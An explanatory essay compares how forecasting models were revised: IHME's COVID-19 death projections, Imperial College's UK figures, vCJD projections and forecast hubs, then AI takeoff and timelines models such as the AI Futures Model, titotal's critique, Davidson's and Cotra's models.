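In public, IHME attributed the increase mainly to behaviour. IHME (2020) announced that the new total reflected rising mobility in most states and the easing of restrictions expected in 31 states by 11 May. In a television interview reported by Halon (2020), in *IHME director explains big spike in COVID death projections*, Murray named phone data on mobility as the main driver. The notes published with the update, reprinted in WNC Times' *The latest projection from the University of Washington* (2020), gave a fuller explanation, attributing the increase to "the combined effects of death model updates" and the new treatment of mobility and policy. In July Murray wrote that IHME had updated the model because of the long, slow decline in deaths, which the first model had not predicted.

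Ruth Etzioni, who builds disease models at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, objected the day after the announcement. In *Giving Models and Modelers a Bad Name* (2020), Etzioni pointed out that, according to the update notes, the number of bell curves had gone up to 29 so that deaths would fall less steeply than before. If the curves were still two days apart, the last one now peaked 28 days after the estimated peak instead of 12. Etzioni argued that this change alone could explain a substantial part of the increase.

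IHME published only two of the four runs that a proper split needs, but other evidence narrows down the answer.

Newly reported deaths can have directly added only a small part of the 62,000 increase in projected deaths. The old model's last release came out on 29 April, when the US count was about 61,000. By 4 May the count was above 68,000, according to GeekWire. Even if the old model had predicted no deaths between those dates, the new deaths would account for only about 7,000 of the increase. Their indirect effect was larger, because they showed that the old curve had the wrong shape. As of 4 May, the old projection allowed for only about 4,400 more deaths by August, but the count was rising by about 1,500 a day and would have passed the projection within three days.

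European countries provide a rough control group. IHME had not yet applied the hybrid to them, but their projections also rose on 4 May:

| | Previous projection | Projection of 4 May | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (hybrid) | 72,433 | 134,475 | 86% |
| United Kingdom | 27,100 | 40,555 | 50% |
| Germany | 6,922 | 8,543 | 23% |
| France | 25,096 | 28,859 | 15% |
| Italy | 27,777 | 31,458 | 13% |
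| Spain | 25,231 | 27,727 | 10% |

These increases came from new data and, presumably, from the larger number of bell curves. If the same causes had raised the US figure by between 10% and 50%, they would explain roughly 7,000 to 36,000 of the 62,000 additional deaths. The transmission model and the changes in behaviour would explain the other 26,000 to 55,000. The estimate of 36,000 is probably too high, because the UK had just changed how it measured deaths by adding those outside hospitals to its official count. But 7,000 is probably too low, because Italy and Spain were further past their peaks than the United States, so the shape of the curve had less effect on their totals.

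Other teams' forecasts also suggest that part of the increase was IHME catching up with them. In mid-April, IHME's forecast of daily deaths was the lowest in one large collection, according to *The Psychology Underlying Biased Forecasts of COVID-19 Cases and Deaths*. On 1 May, three days before the update, the forecasts published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) averaged about 90,000 deaths by 1 June, the blog Avian Flu Diary (2020) reported. IHME's old model was then projecting 18,000 fewer deaths, even though its projection ran two months longer.

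The transmission model's contribution to the increase cannot be separated from that of mobility and lifted restrictions. IHME had used phone data in the old equations since 17 April, but only to estimate how strongly each type of restriction affected the timing of the peak. Once a state had passed its peak, extra movement could not raise the number of deaths those equations projected. Behaviour would therefore account for almost none of the increase if the structure were changed last, but might account for a large share if it were changed first. To measure that share, IHME would have had to run the hybrid model with mobility held at its April level and no restrictions lifted.

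The assumption about restrictions had also changed. According to the FactCheck.org article *Trump Falsely Claims COVID-19 Death Projection Assumes ‘No Mitigation’*, the old model assumed that all restrictions would stay in force, while the new one assumed that those already lifted or about to be lifted would stay lifted until August and that the others would remain.

Two smaller comparisons suggest that the lifting of restrictions did not explain the whole increase. New York had lifted no restrictions, but its projection rose by at least 2,000. In Washington State, Etzioni noted, policy and mobility had changed little through April, yet the projection rose from 877 to 1,159 within about a week. With 834 deaths already reported, the number still to come went from 43 to 325. The governor had just allowed some outdoor activities to resume, which may explain some of that rise. IHME's next update,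 on 10 May, added six more days of data with the hybrid model already in place, and raised the national total by only 2,709 (2%), to 137,184. IHME's *People Begin Moving About as States Open Up* (2020) attributed that increase mainly to mobility.

### Whether the new model was better

By 4 August about 157,000 Americans had died. The hybrid model's projection was 14% too low and the old model's was 54% too low, but both depended on assumptions that didn't hold. Some states never imposed the restrictions that the old model assumed, and many lifted more restrictions than the hybrid model assumed.

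Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, argues that the death toll did not prove IHME's April model wrong. The model's web page was headed "COVID-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020", so in Schroeder's view the 60,000 deaths were a conditional projection for a best case, and people who read the figure as a forecast missed how alarming it was. Schroeder acknowledges that Murray and others at IHME also spoke of it as a forecast.

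This defence works for the national total but not for the shape of the curve. Italy and Spain had imposed strict, lasting restrictions, which largely met the model's condition. Deaths there still declined far more slowly than they had risen, whereas a bell curve falls as fast as it rises.

Comparisons of the replacement's accuracy gave mixed results, and each group's model did best in its own test. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared eight models that covered several countries. Among the versions released in July, IHME's had the lowest typical error 12 weeks ahead, at 23.7%. But this was IHME's third model, which had replaced the 4 May hybrid after little more than three weeks and used a more flexible fit of deaths to cases instead of bell curves. Murray also co-wrote the comparison, though its code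 and data are public. *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting* (2020), by a rival team, compared that team's model with IHME's on state-level deaths 12 days ahead. The rival model was more accurate on all six dates between May and September.

In spring 2020, changing the equations may have mattered less than the state of the data. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) evaluated four models of daily deaths in New York State from late March to early June and found that none stood out as more accurate. Only about 10% of their predictions came within 10% of the recorded figure, regardless of how far ahead they were made.

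The link between mobility and infection also weakened soon after IHME added it to its model. Murray wrote in July that phone data had been highly predictive early on but were less so by May, possibly because people who went out more were also wearing masks. The third model therefore added mask use and several other variables. Adding mobility had been reasonable, but IHME had estimated its effect from a few unusual weeks.

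### Imperial College's two figures

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London led by Neil Ferguson published a report that included a projection of about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain. On 25 March, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that UK deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. Some commentators reported this as a drastic downgrade, as if the team had found the virus to be 25 times less dangerous.

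The first figure assumed that neither the government nor the public would do anything about the epidemic. The report called this unlikely, and projected 2.2 million deaths for the United States on the same assumption. The second figure assumed that the lockdown announced on 23 March would continue. Ferguson explained the next day that the estimates of how deadly the virus was had not changed, and that the team now thought it spread slightly more easily, which on its own would have raised the projected deaths. The original report already included scenarios with strict, long-lasting restrictions in which deaths stayed in the thousands or low tens of thousands. Both figures came from broadly the same model, and nearly all of the difference between them came from the policy each assumed.

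The lower figure proved too small, as UK hospital deaths alone passed 20,000 on 25 April, with the lockdown still in force. This counts against the second projection but does not test the first, which assumed a condition that never held.

In May, President Trump dismissed IHME's projection of 134,000 deaths, wrongly saying that it "assumes no mitigation". The projection assumed that most existing restrictions would continue. In the same remarks, he said that more than 2 million deaths had been avoided, a figure that does correspond to Imperial's scenario without restrictions.

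### Variant CJD: an epidemic that failed to appear

Projections for variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD) fell by a much larger factor, and new data caused most of that fall. People catch this fatal brain disease mainly by eating beef from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or "mad cow disease". British doctors identified the first cases in 1996, after millions of people had probably eaten infected meat. Nobody knew how many had caught the disease or how long symptoms took to appear.

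Modellers worked backwards from the deaths:

deaths in year t = sum over earlier years s of [infections in year s × chance that the disease takes t − s years to kill]

A small number of early deaths could mean that few people were infected, or that many were and most will die later. Suppose ten people have died within ten years of exposure. If half of all infected people die within ten years, there were about 20 infections. If only one in a thousand does, there were about 10,000, and nearly all of the deaths are still to come. Both estimates use the same equation, and only more years of observation can show which is right.

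In 1997 Simon Cousens and colleagues estimated that there would eventually be between 75 and 80,000 cases of variant CJD. In 2000 Azra Ghani and colleagues put the range at 63 to 136,000. Newspapers tended to report the upper limits, which were never central estimates. Annual deaths reached 28 in 2000 and then declined, which would have been very unlikely if many slow infections were still developing. By 2003 Ghani and colleagues, using a similar kind of model and data on 121 deaths, expected about 40 more deaths, with a 95% range of 9 to 540. The UK total has since reached 178, or 57 more.

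The model made one important structural assumption by covering only people with a certain genetic type, about 40% of the population. Every patient tested until then had that type, but in 2016 a patient with a different type died of the disease. Surveys of stored appendix tissue also suggested that far more people carry the abnormal protein than have fallen ill. When Ghani and colleagues included an early survey of this kind, their best estimate rose from 40 further deaths to 100 and the upper limit from 540 to 2,600. The decline in deaths is strong evidence about the group the model covered but much weaker evidence about everyone else.

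### What happens when many teams answer the same question

IHME's revision would have been easier to interpret if several teams had run different equations on the same data and assumptions. In spring 2020 the CDC was already publishing separate teams' forecasts together to show how they compared and how much uncertainty there was. But the teams used different assumptions about restrictions as well as different methods (CDC, 2020), so the spread between their forecasts did not measure the effect of model structure alone.

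Katriona Shea and colleagues gave the teams behind 17 models the same information about a mid-sized US county and asked each to project the effects of four reopening policies over six months. The projected numbers of infections differed widely, but the models' rankings of the policies from most to fewest infections were largely the same. A decision that depends only on the ranking of the options may therefore stay the same even if a change in model structure greatly alters the projected totals.

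The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran with the CDC, collected forecasts from dozens of teams every week and combined them into an average, called an *ensemble*. In 2022, Estee Cramer and colleagues evaluated its forecasts of deaths. About two-thirds of the individual models did better than a baseline that assumed no change. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate, though individual models sometimes beat it.

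Averaging helps most when models with different structures err in opposite directions. If one model is 40% too low and another is 30% too high, their average is 5% too low. The bell curve tended to give totals that were too low because it could not represent slow declines or second waves. Transmission models often forecast too high. Sudhakar and colleagues found that one for the area around Austin, Texas, predicted too many hospital patients, especially during surges and at longer range. Friedman and colleagues suggest that transmission models overestimate because most of them leave out how people become more careful and governments intervene when an outbreak gets worse.

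An average cannot correct an error that all the models share. Velma Lopez and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million of the hub's forecasts of COVID-19 cases. The ensemble again did better than most of its members. But when cases were rising in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the ranges that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained fewer than half of them. Most models had followed the recent trend, and few predicted when it would turn.

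A second project, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, made the assumptions explicit. Its organisers specified, for instance, how many people would be vaccinated and how contagious a new variant would be, and every team projected the following months under the same scenarios. Emily Howerton and colleagues (2023) could therefore check whether each scenario had come true and, if it had, whether the models had been accurate. While a scenario stayed close to reality, the ensemble was more reliable than any single model, and its ranges contained about the expected share of outcomes. Scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until a variant arrived that none of them had included.

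## How AI takeoff models are built, and which assumptions carry the forecast

In models of AI takeoff, better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, much as each infected person in an epidemic can infect others. A small change in the strength of this loop can change the forecast greatly, as it did when each infected person passed the virus to 0.95 others instead of 0.9. Epidemiologists can estimate that number within weeks from cases and deaths, but AI forecasters have had very little to measure.

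The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, is one of the most detailed of these models. Its central quantity is *effective compute*, the computation used to train an AI multiplied by gains in software efficiency. If a company trains with three times as much computation, and its software needs half as much as before for the same result, effective compute rises sixfold.

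### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. In the original version, the modellers plot METR's time horizon against effective compute, extend the trend to the horizon they think an Automated Coder needs, and read off the effective compute required. They use effective compute rather than calendar time because growth in chips and staff may slow. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that companies cannot keep expanding both at the present pace into the 2030s unless AI has automated a lot by then.

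AI also helps with coding before it can do all of it. In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so those that still need people limit overall progress. Adding coders also brings diminishing returns. By default, quadrupling coding labour only doubles its value.

The time horizon is hard to use for this stage because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added two alternatives in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates *uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up coding. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and, in a simple version, assume the remainder doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the remainder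 doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If an Automated Coder needed an uplift of 40 instead, it would take only about five months longer.

In the second stage, AI automates *research taste*, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. The December model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI replaces each researcher whose taste it surpasses. Replacing the weakest researchers makes little difference, but the effect is much larger once everyone relies on AI's choices. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher.

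In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The modellers track it until it reaches *superintelligence*, which they define as outperforming the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin that the best humans have over the median professional. They say the way they convert research ability into general ability is very rough. This stage takes months in some simulations, but in others self-improvement stalls and progress has to wait for more chips.

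With Lifland's parameters, the December model gave a 26% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland used his judgement to raise these to 30% and 60%, largely because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

### The growth law

All three stages use an equation that economists developed for research in general, known as the Jones model:

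dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, t is time, and dS/dt is how fast efficiency improves. R is research effort, which in this model is research taste multiplied by the rate at which the company runs experiments. The parameter β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, R / S^β. If β is zero, the same effort always produces the same percentage gain, but if β is positive, that gain shrinks as S grows.

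The median value of β in December 2025 was about 0.32, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 24% more research than the one before. Suppose AI permanently doubles a company's research effort and nothing else changes. Efficiency grows twice as fast at first, but by the time it has risen ninefold, its growth rate has fallen back to its original level.

The April 2025 model had in effect set β to zero before full automation of coding, so a twofold uplift permanently doubled the pace of software progress. In the AXRP interview, Lifland illustrated the mistake with a hypothetical AI that could speed up today's research a millionfold. Even that AI would make little progress if software were already close to its physical limits.

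A model can use the same law with far fewer parts. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the product of about 15 hours' work, replaces R with two inputs:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is human research labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much progress increases when labour and computing power increase. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating half of the tasks doubles the labour available for each remaining one, and automating 90% multiplies it by ten. This model doesn't use time horizons or research taste, so its date of about 2032 is a useful check on forecasts that do, although both models share the growth law and could share its faults.

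### Why one ratio dominates takeoff

Once AI does all the research, research effort depends on how efficient the software is. Suppose each doubling of efficiency raises research effort by *m* doublings. Progress accelerates if *m* is greater than β, because effort then grows faster than the problems get harder, and slows down if *m* is smaller.

The modellers summarise this contest in a single ratio, *b*. It is the time that one doubling of AI's uplift to research takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took:

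b = 2^(β/m − 1)

The December medians were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, which gives a b of about 1.2, so each doubling of uplift takes about 20% longer than the last. In the April 2025 model, b was about 0.7, so each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes 6 months, ten doublings take this many months:

6 × (1 + b + b² + … + b⁹) = 6 × (1 − b¹⁰) / (1 − b)

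| b | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (April 2025 model) | 19 months | about a week |
| 1.0 | 5 years | 6 months |
| 1.2 (December 2025 median) | 13 years | 2 years 7 months |

For b = 1, the total is ten times six months. Halving the first doubling to 3 months would halve every total in the table, while changing b from 0.7 to 1.2 multiplies the total by eight. Even with a perfect measurement of the present speed of AI research, a forecaster who didn't know b couldn't tell whether takeoff will last two years or more than ten.

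The modellers are very uncertain about b. They run the model many times, drawing each parameter at random from a range, and count the results. Successive doublings get faster only if b is below 1. With Lifland's parameters, b was below 1 in 38% of the December simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. Early dates and fast takeoffs tended to occur together. Among simulations in which AI overtook human coders in 2027, 35% had a b below the April model's value.

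The table covers only improvement in research taste. The full model adds growth in computing power, so its takeoffs are faster than b alone implies, and 13 years is not its forecast. It also includes further gains from automated coding, and it limits how good research taste can become. Without some limit, a b of 0.7 would allow infinitely many doublings within 20 months.

The modellers changed b from 0.7 to 1.2 largely because they revised the model's structure. In April 2025 they guessed how long humans alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, and divided by AI's speed-up. For example, three years of human work would take about seven months at five times human speed. They inferred b from the first of these guesses. In December they calculated it from three estimates: how much taste varies among human researchers, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder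 to find. They took the first mostly from surveys, and based the second on how fast AI had passed through the human range in other skills.

Re-estimating these parameters can also change b substantially. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, early results from an evaluation of research taste led Lifland to raise the rate at which AI's taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and the ratio between top and median researchers from 3.7 to 4. Changes of that size would raise m by about 16%. Applied to the December medians, they would lower b to about 1.07 and cut the 13 years to just under seven. Kokotajlo's rate of 3, with the same ratio of 4, would lower b to about 0.9 and the total to a little over three years. This rough calculation therefore puts the two forecasters' values of b on opposite sides of 1, although they use the same equations.

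The short final doublings are also why the modellers added training runs in August 2026. When b is 0.7, the tenth doubling takes about a week, less time than a company needs to train a new model.

### Switching one assumption at a time

A modeller can find out which assumptions matter by changing one at a time and rerunning the model with the rest at their central values. The most revealing test of the December model changed the shape of the time-horizon trend. The model usually treats this trend as *superexponential*, meaning that each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last. Kokotajlo made the trend exponential, so that every doubling takes the same amount, and the forecast for the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. Kokotajlo then also shortened the present doubling time to about 4 months, the pace of the most recent models.

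| Trend in time horizon | Doubling time of 5.5 months | Doubling time of 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 2029 | not published |
| Exponential | 2034 | 2030 |

Changing the shape of the trend moved the forecast by five years at the slower pace, and switching to a faster pace then moved it back by four. Without the missing run, nobody can tell how much the shape matters at the faster pace. Kokotajlo also doubted that the other parameters should stay fixed. If the time horizon grows only exponentially, it never becomes infinite, even for an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length. A given horizon would then have to mean something different, and an Automated Coder might need a shorter one.

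The size of the effect also depends on how far the modeller moves the assumption. METR found that the parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling gets could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That 21-year range reflects both the model's sensitivity to the parameter and how little anyone knows about its value. A modeller who tested a narrower range of values would make the same parameter look less important.

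Changing an assumption can also show how it affects the result. One reader noticed that takeoff, the period from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, lengthened from 2.7 years to more than four when each doubling of the time horizon did not get easier. This was unexpected because the time horizon is supposed to matter only in the first stage, before the Automated Coder. One of the model's developers then set the present doubling time to 9.5 months instead, which delayed the Automated Coder by about the same amount, and takeoff again lasted a little over four years. Takeoff probably took longer in both cases because it began later, when computing power was growing more slowly.

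The December model's date for the Automated Coder depended most on its assumptions about the shape of the trend, the present doubling time and the horizon required. Its takeoff forecast depended most on how fast AI's taste improves. These tests are seriously limited because modellers can vary only the assumptions they know they have made. The April 2025 model left out diminishing returns, for example, and its modellers could not have discovered the omission by changing its settings.

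### titotal's critique of the April 2025 model

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the April timelines model after reading its code. The model was built to forecast the arrival of the *superhuman coder*, an AI that would match a company's whole coding staff even if the company had 30 copies of each person, all working 30 times as fast. This is a stronger milestone than the Automated Coder.

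titotal's main target was the accelerating time-horizon trend, to which the authors gave a weight of about 40–45%. The time horizon for 80% success started at 15 minutes and the first doubling took 4.5 months. Each later doubling took 10% less time, as in the doubling example earlier. The doubling times then add up to a finite total, however many there are:

4.5 / 0.10 = 45 months

After 45 months the time horizon is infinite, whatever its starting value. To see how little the starting value matters, suppose that a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of ten working years, at 2,000 hours a year. Before any allowance for AI speeding up research, the wait is:

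| Starting time horizon | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

If the trend is accelerating, making the starting ability 60 billion times smaller delays the forecast date by only eight months. A Reddit user had tried the same change in the full simulation, which also includes slower trends. The most likely date was still in 2026, but the median moved to 2035.

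The curve did depend partly on data. If the present doubling time were 9 months instead of 4.5, the time horizon would become infinite after 90 months. The same would happen if the present doubling time stayed at 4.5 months but each doubling took 5% less time than the last, instead of 10%. The present doubling time came partly from measurement, whereas the 10% was a judgement that the authors entered with no uncertainty.

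titotal also argued that the data could not identify the right curve. METR's graph had only 11 points. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, and could hardly tell the fits apart. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other had reached a time horizon of only a few months by then. Six further stories about the same points put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. titotal endorsed none of them, and most still gave a date within ten years.

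The authors had offered several reasons for acceleration. One was that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, but titotal pointed out that this would make progress look faster than it was. Another was that an AI able to do month-long tasks might need few new skills for year-long ones. titotal doubted this, partly because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of long projects.

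Other objections concerned the rest of the model:

- The "exponential" version also accelerated, because the code added a speed-up from AI-assisted research. Run backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI assistance sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30% between 2022 and 2024.
- A second method appeared to begin with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The simulation instead used dates that each forecaster had chosen. titotal at first called the write-up false on this point, but withdrew the word after finding those dates in one of its tables.
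- The authors had publicly shared a graph of the time-horizon trend that did not come from the model.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and they paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They conceded that the graph did not show a typical run of the model, dropped the argument about release dates and agreed that the RE-Bench step might not belong in the model. They also agreed to make clear that the "exponential" version accelerated and that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement. An update that titotal had seen shortly before publishing already treated the 10% as uncertain.

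They disagreed that a model should leave out important causes that nobody has measured. An exponential trend with no feedback from AI research also assumes that feedback is zero. They still considered theirs the least bad model available, and said that publishing it let others find its faults. They added that someone who ruled out built-in acceleration should still put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%. titotal had already answered the general point by recommending plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. That is good advice where such plans exist, but some decisions, such as how soon to prepare a safety measure, depend on a date.

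Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their median forecast, then edited the reply to say that it plausibly would. The reply largely left unanswered the objection about how much AI speeds up research, because the authors had not had time to examine it. In December they concluded that the April model had exaggerated this speed-up, partly because it left out diminishing returns and partly because of a bug in how the code filled in values between the present and the superhuman coder. titotal had questioned this part of the model but had not identified the missing diminishing returns. In the AXRP interview, Lifland also credited another critic, Peter Johnson, with comments that helped reveal problems.

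The new model moved further from titotal's view on acceleration, giving it about 90% of the weight, with a wide range for its strength. Lifland argues that AI will eventually outperform humans at tasks of any length, so its time horizon must at some point become infinite. The April write-up had noted that the time horizon could stay finite even then, because METR grades AI on whether it succeeds, not on whether it beats a human. titotal had pointed out that the forecasters did not endorse the argument, and doubted that an infinite time horizon was reasonable, since even a horizon of a thousand years would imply an extremely powerful AI. Even if Lifland is right, the argument does not give a date. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether a curve that reached infinity in 2045 would be just as legitimate, Lifland said that relying on intuition was unavoidable until forecasters agree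 on a trend.

In the August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues nearly conceded this point. They listed disagreement about acceleration among the time horizon's "huge weaknesses" and gave uplift the most weight instead. The April forecast has held up better than its equations. By November 2026 they expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but they based this on METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research, not on evidence that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

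### Other structures, and the experiment bottleneck

Tom Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model supplied much of the AI Futures Model's structure. Davidson's model divides AI research into many tasks and automates them as effective compute grows. He started from estimates of the computation that would match a human brain, not from a benchmark, to set the effective compute needed for full automation. His model also automates hardware research, which the AI Futures Model leaves out. GATE, from the research group Epoch AI, sets the requirement in a similar way but models the whole economy, with investment in AI responding to the returns from automation. Both models continue past full automation of AI research, though their developers don't claim that the models describe that period well.

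The model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts after AI has automated AI research. Its three main parameters are the initial speed-up, the returns to software research (*r*) and the distance to the limits of software efficiency. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, which corresponds to *b* below 1. As software approaches its limits, *r* falls and progress slows. Davidson and Houlden assume that research labour rises in proportion to software efficiency while computing power stays constant. The AI Futures Model instead includes growth in computing power and focuses on the quality of AI's research choices.

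The models also have to settle whether the computing power available for experiments is a bottleneck. AI researchers test ideas by training and running models, so a company with unlimited automated staff but a fixed number of chips might have a long queue of untested ideas. The AI Futures Model combines the two inputs like this:

X = [a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

X is the rate of getting through experiments, C is computing power for experiments, L is coding labour and *a* is the weight on computing power. The parameter ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. With equal weights and a fixed supply of chips, extra labour multiplies the rate of experiments as follows:

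| ρ | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | no limit |
| −0.155 (the AI Futures Model's median) | 6.7 | 87 |
| −1 | 2 | 2 |

The first two rows are similar for a hundredfold increase in labour but very different for an unlimited one. They would therefore be hard to distinguish using evidence from ordinary research teams, yet takeoff depends on the difference. METR's simpler model multiplies labour by computing power, as in the first row, so it never reaches a ceiling. The AI Futures Model uses different weights from the table, and Lifland recalled that unlimited coding labour would speed up its research about 15 times. The 90% range for that figure was 2 to 201.

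The modellers based their estimates partly on surveys that asked researchers questions such as how much slower their work would be with a tenth of the computing power. The answers are informative about moderate changes, but no company has ever increased its staff a hundredfold without adding chips. A large automated workforce might also need less computing power, either by designing experiments that use less of it or by choosing research that needs fewer experiments. Lifland cited the second possibility as a reason to expect a somewhat faster takeoff than the model predicts.

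Better research taste can also ease the bottleneck, because better choices get more out of each experiment without more chips. The AI Futures Project therefore expects the fastest takeoffs to come from taste rather than coding. This argument depends on how far taste can improve. In the model, an AI about nine standard deviations above the median researcher would get roughly 50 times as much from each experiment, before allowing for any limit on taste. A survey with 12 responses suggested that the assumed relationship holds approximately between good and top human researchers, but there are no observations beyond that range.

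## What moved AI timelines and takeoff forecasts from 2020 to August 2026

Between 2020 and 2026, the dates forecast by the best-known models of AI progress moved from about 2050 to around 2030, although one revision delayed them by five years. The modellers rarely published the runs that would separate the effect of changing a model's structure from the effect of new data, but they gave enough figures to estimate the two effects for most of the revisions.

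### From biological anchors to the Full Takeoff Model

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated when companies could train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, using "biological anchors" such as the computing capacity of the human brain. The highest anchor was 10⁴⁵ operations, a guess at all the computation animal brains have done during evolution. Cotra then projected growth in spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms to find when a company could afford the training. Cotra's median estimate was about 2050.

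Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy used this approach too, but with AI speeding up research before it could do all of it. In the report's Full Takeoff Model, an AI trained with the equivalent of 10³² operations can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and one trained with 10³⁶ can do all of them. Davidson estimates that automating half of all tasks would multiply output by two to eight, depending on how much the tasks still done by humans slow down the rest.

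The date from this model appears in different places as 2040, 2043 and 2044, because it comes from different runs.

| Run | Cotra's model | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|
| Median of many simulations with varying training requirements | 2053 | 2043 |
| Single run with the requirement fixed at 10³⁶ | 2050 | 2044 |
| The same run, if AI can make up for less training by thinking for longer | not modelled | about 2039 |

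The 2040 figure, which later writers took from the model's interactive version, probably comes from the last row. The simulations in the first row also include the option of thinking for longer, so the ten-year difference in that row better measures the whole revision.

Most of those ten years came from changes to the model's structure. Davidson attributes about six years to AI's help with research and its effect on the economy, and about two to an input projection, faster growth in spending on training. Some other changes pushed the date later. Davidson also used a stricter definition, AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks, and raised the training requirement tenfold in the simulations to allow for this. If both forecasts had been for the same event, the revision would have been larger than ten years.

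Davidson also used the model to estimate takeoff, but defined it as the time AI takes to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. A simple calculation that left out AI's own contribution to progress gave 8 years. Modelling investment more carefully raised this to 12, and adding AI's contribution cut it to 5. The simulations then gave a median of about 3 years, partly because they excluded cases in which AI should already have been automating much more of the economy than it was. Davidson expected going from full automation to superintelligence to take less than a year.

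If the requirement for full automation stays at 10³⁶ and the gap between 20% and 100% automation widens, AI starts helping with research earlier. Full automation then comes sooner, but takeoff lasts longer.

### Measured growth replaces assumed growth

By 2025 the research group Epoch AI had measured several of the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson had to assume. John Crox put the new figures into Davidson's equations in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). Effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original version.

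Crox also lowered the training requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations. The new figure starts from the leading models of late 2024, which had used the equivalent of about 10²⁷ operations and could, in Crox's judgement, automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute, and going from 2.5% to 100% takes about a 200,000-fold increase.

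Crox published the results of making each change separately, which gives all four runs:

| | Original growth rates | Measured growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original training requirement | 2040 | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 | late 2028 |

The date moved by 11 to 12 years with no change to the equations. If the growth rates are changed first, they account for about five and a half years of the shift and the lower requirement for about six. If the requirement is changed first, it accounts for about eight years and the growth rates for about three and a half. Crox attributes about half of the shift to the growth rates, which is true only if they are changed first.

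The growth rates are measurements, but the lower requirement depends heavily on the 2.5% figure. Crox put the plausible range at 1–10% and acknowledged that it was hard to base on evidence. Scenarios that also varied other assumptions ran from 2026 to 2035, averaging 2030. In the central run, AI reaches 20% automation in 2026 instead of 2036, so takeoff, as Davidson defines it, shortens from about four years to between two and three.

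Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error in the growth rates to algorithms. It compares assumed growth of 3.6-fold a year with measured growth of 10.7-fold, figures that differ somewhat from Crox's. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that algorithms became about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI measured a factor of 3. Correcting that assumption alone would raise the assumed growth from 3.6-fold to about 8.3-fold a year, closing about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

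Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the part of the model with the least research behind it. Cotra's estimate relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra then reduced the rate, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test but not for transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like image recognition. The correction therefore came partly from new measurements and partly from reversing Cotra's judgement about the old ones.

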